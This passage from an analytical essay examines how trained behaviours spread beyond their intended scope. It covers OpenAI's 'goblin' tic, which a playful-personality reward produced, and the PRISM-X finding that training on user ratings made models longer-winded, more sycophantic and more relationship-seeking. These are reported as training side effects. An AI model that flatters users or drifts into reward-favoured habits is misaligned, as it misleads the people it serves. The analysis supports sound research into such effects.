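ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". A short prompt described it as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language, but didn't mention goblins. During reinforcement learning, a reward signal encouraged answers that fit this personality.

OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. The reward therefore favored a feature that often accompanied playfulness. Similarly, revising an email for length can also remove its greeting.

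Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions appeared in conversations where the user had not selected Nerdy.

OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt to find out whether the habit was spreading. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

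Two increases can be equal in proportion but very different in size. For example, mentions might rise from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it (these figures are invented). Most users would never see the second change, but it is still complete transfer in relative terms. In the toy model of the Jared feedback, an equal rise for Jared and the landlord would mean that training had changed only the weight they share.

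Equal growth also leaves the ratio between the two rates unchanged, so the 78-fold gap probably came mostly from something other than this stretch of training, such as the prompt's call for playful language. The gap shows where the goblins were concentrated, but it is weak evidence that the reward caused that concentration.

### When outputs become training data

Spillover through shared weights is only one route. OpenAI also described a loop in which the model's own outputs carry a habit into later training:

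1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model generates during training.
4. Some of those answers go into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes more likely to use the word.

Preference data can have the same effect. The fourth step matters most for scope, because a reused answer can lose its original condition. If a goblin metaphor appears in a fine-tuning example without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns directly to use such metaphors in ordinary answers. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

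C3PO could run into this problem if a user trained one correction on top of another. Suppose the Jared feedback has already spilled over and made the landlord emails a little shorter. When the user adds a second correction, the pipeline collects the current model's answers as the behavior to preserve. Those include the shortened landlord emails, so the preservation terms would help keep them short. Storing answers from the original model would avoid this, but it would require working out which earlier changes the user wanted to keep.

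### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For later training, the company removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

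As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding app. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." This is verbal feedback kept in the prompt, with its scope written out. The model still has to judge what is relevant, however, and models often misjudge this when applying stored preferences.

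The word filter may not be enough either. *A balloon effect* (2026) describes a model that was told it loves snails and then asked to write only numbers. Earlier work had shown that a second model trained on such numbers can pick up the preference, even though the numbers never mention snails. When the researchers banned digits, the model wrote "snail" over and over. When they banned the word, the model misspelled it. Similarly, an answer that doesn't mention goblins could still carry some of the style that produced them. A habit picked up in training may leave fainter traces than an explicit instruction to love snails, so the snail results don't show that the filter failed, but they are a reason to test the filtered model.

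The word "goblin" is easy to search for, but if ChatGPT had started writing slightly shorter emails, there would have been no word to count and no odd phrase for an employee to report.

### How much a company's retrospective can establish

The goblin case differs from the Jared case. A company rather than a user wrote the style description, which defined a whole personality instead of correcting one behavior. Training used reinforcement learning with a reward signal instead of expanding one sentence into preference pairs, and it apparently included no preservation terms. The case is best read as evidence that a behavior trained under one written condition can appear outside that condition in a real product. It can't be used to estimate how often C3PO would fail.

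The evidence about cause is good but incomplete. OpenAI had access to the rewards, training samples and production traffic, which no outsider has, and it found a specific reward that favored creature words. Mentions rose by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. This fits complete transfer from Nerdy, but it fits about as well with some other part of training having made the words more common everywhere. Transfer is the better explanation because of the reward audit.

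A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a much stronger test, but OpenAI reported none. It also didn't report how many datasets the audit covered or how large the reward's preference was. OpenAI acknowledged that the habit "may have started earlier" than GPT-5.1. If it did, the reward didn't create the habit but could still have amplified it, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen words a model already produces sometimes.

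The further increase in goblin mentions in GPT-5.5 could have come from its training data, which contained goblins, from the faulty reward, which may also have been used in its training, or from both. A laboratory experiment suggests that reuse or repeated training mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to mention goblins under a similar playful-mentor prompt, the rate was 62 points higher under that prompt than under others, so most of the habit did not carry over to other prompts.

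Evidence from outside OpenAI confirms the habit of using creature words better than it explains it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI published its account, quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, as seeing these words in its own traffic, where no instruction discouraged them. But the author couldn't bring out the habit directly. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G, and it didn't mention goblins in ten conversations about fantasy. The author took this as evidence against a training artifact, but OpenAI's explanation soon pointed to training. The habit appeared in metaphors, so asking about creatures was a poor way to test for it.

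### What happened when people's ratings became training data

In the goblin case, a company designed the reward. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the training signal comes from users. In 2023, 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to talk to four models without knowing which was which. All the models used Llama-3.1-8B, except for some of the prompted versions.

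| Model | How it used people's preferences | Average first answer | Chosen as best first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Not at all | 306 characters | 22.0% |
| Prompted | A description of the user in the prompt | 262 characters | 17.7% |
| Pooled training | DPO on everyone's ratings | About 355 characters | 28.5% |
| Personalized training | A version of DPO that also learns a short code for each user | About 355 characters | 31.8% |

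Training made the answers longer. Kirk and colleagues report an increase of 71 characters in the first answer and 297 over a whole conversation, but they compare the two trained models with the other two combined. Compared with the unmodified model alone, the first answer was about 49 characters, or 16%, longer. The first answer is a better measure than the whole conversation, because people may have talked longer with models they liked.

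GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for other traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool. They also gave more specific answers (up 0.46) and were slightly less opinionated (down 0.11). The shifts are modest, and the greater specificity is probably welcome.

### Whether the participants had asked for it

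Participants tended to choose longer answers, though as a group they had not asked for them. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing it. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, participants were no more likely to pick the model with pooled training than the unmodified one in the first choice. The personalized model kept a small lead.

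The participants had also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Some wanted short, direct answers and others wanted expansive ones, so a general increase in length went against what some had asked for. Some also objected to an AI that passes for human, which fits badly with an increase in relationship-seeking behavior. The two trained models learned from ratings, not from these descriptions. A person can ask for brevity and still pick the longer of two answers, and it isn't obvious whether a model should follow the request or the choice.

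Pooling ratings makes this worse for people with unusual preferences. If most raters reward length, training on everyone's ratings also lengthens the answers of someone who asked for short ones. The personalized model could in principle correct this, but participants rated it only 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Most of the benefit seems to have come from changes that all users shared. Separate LoRA weights for each user, as in the C3PO study, would at least stop one person's feedback from changing another person's emails.

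When participants could revise the descriptions they had written in 2023, 248 of the 530 did. Some added exceptions to a rule or made it depend on the topic or task. This suggests that users can supply a rule's missing scope if asked. It doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted, because the original question had invited them to describe different contexts.

### Whether the changes spread across topics

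Participants talked to the models about anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional well-being. The 2023 conversations had covered all of these topics except emotional well-being. The table shows how much higher the trained models scored than the others on each topic.

| Topic | Part of the 2023 data | Sycophancy | Relationship-seeking | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
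| Anything | Yes | +0.53 | +0.72 | +0.35 |
| Values | Yes | +0.46 | +0.58 | +0.52 |
| Controversy | Yes | +0.64 | +0.58 | +0.50 |
| Emotional well-being | No | +0.38 | +0.62 | +0.46 |

The traits clearly carried over to the new topic, with a somewhat smaller rise in sycophancy. This is generalization, but the study can't show whether it is overgeneralization, because the ratings have no stated scope. Someone who preferred a warm answer about religion in 2023 may or may not have wanted warmth in a conversation about stress. Emotional well-being also may not have been entirely new to the models, since the open topic had allowed people to discuss anything, including their feelings.

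A study like this could detect spillover only if participants said where a change should apply and then talked to the trained model about other things. Kirk and colleagues' participants were well suited to this because they could have judged unwanted changes themselves.

### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Having a language model play the users would be much cheaper. Kirk and colleagues tried this by repeating the experiment with GPT-4o, giving it each participant's background and written preferences. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the humans did, but they picked the individual participant's favorite model only 32% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

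The simulated users also favored the first model in the list, ranking it best in 45% of trials, compared with 24% for the humans. An average can still be accurate despite such errors if the order is random, but feedback about Jared concerns one user's wishes, so the individual result matters more.

The simulated messages also sounded less natural than the human ones, averaging 2.3 against 7.3 on a 10-point naturalness scale that rewards informal and fragmentary text. C3PO's generated prompts are probably closer to the simulated messages, so a model trained on those prompts may not recognize "tell jared fri instead" as a request for an email to Jared.
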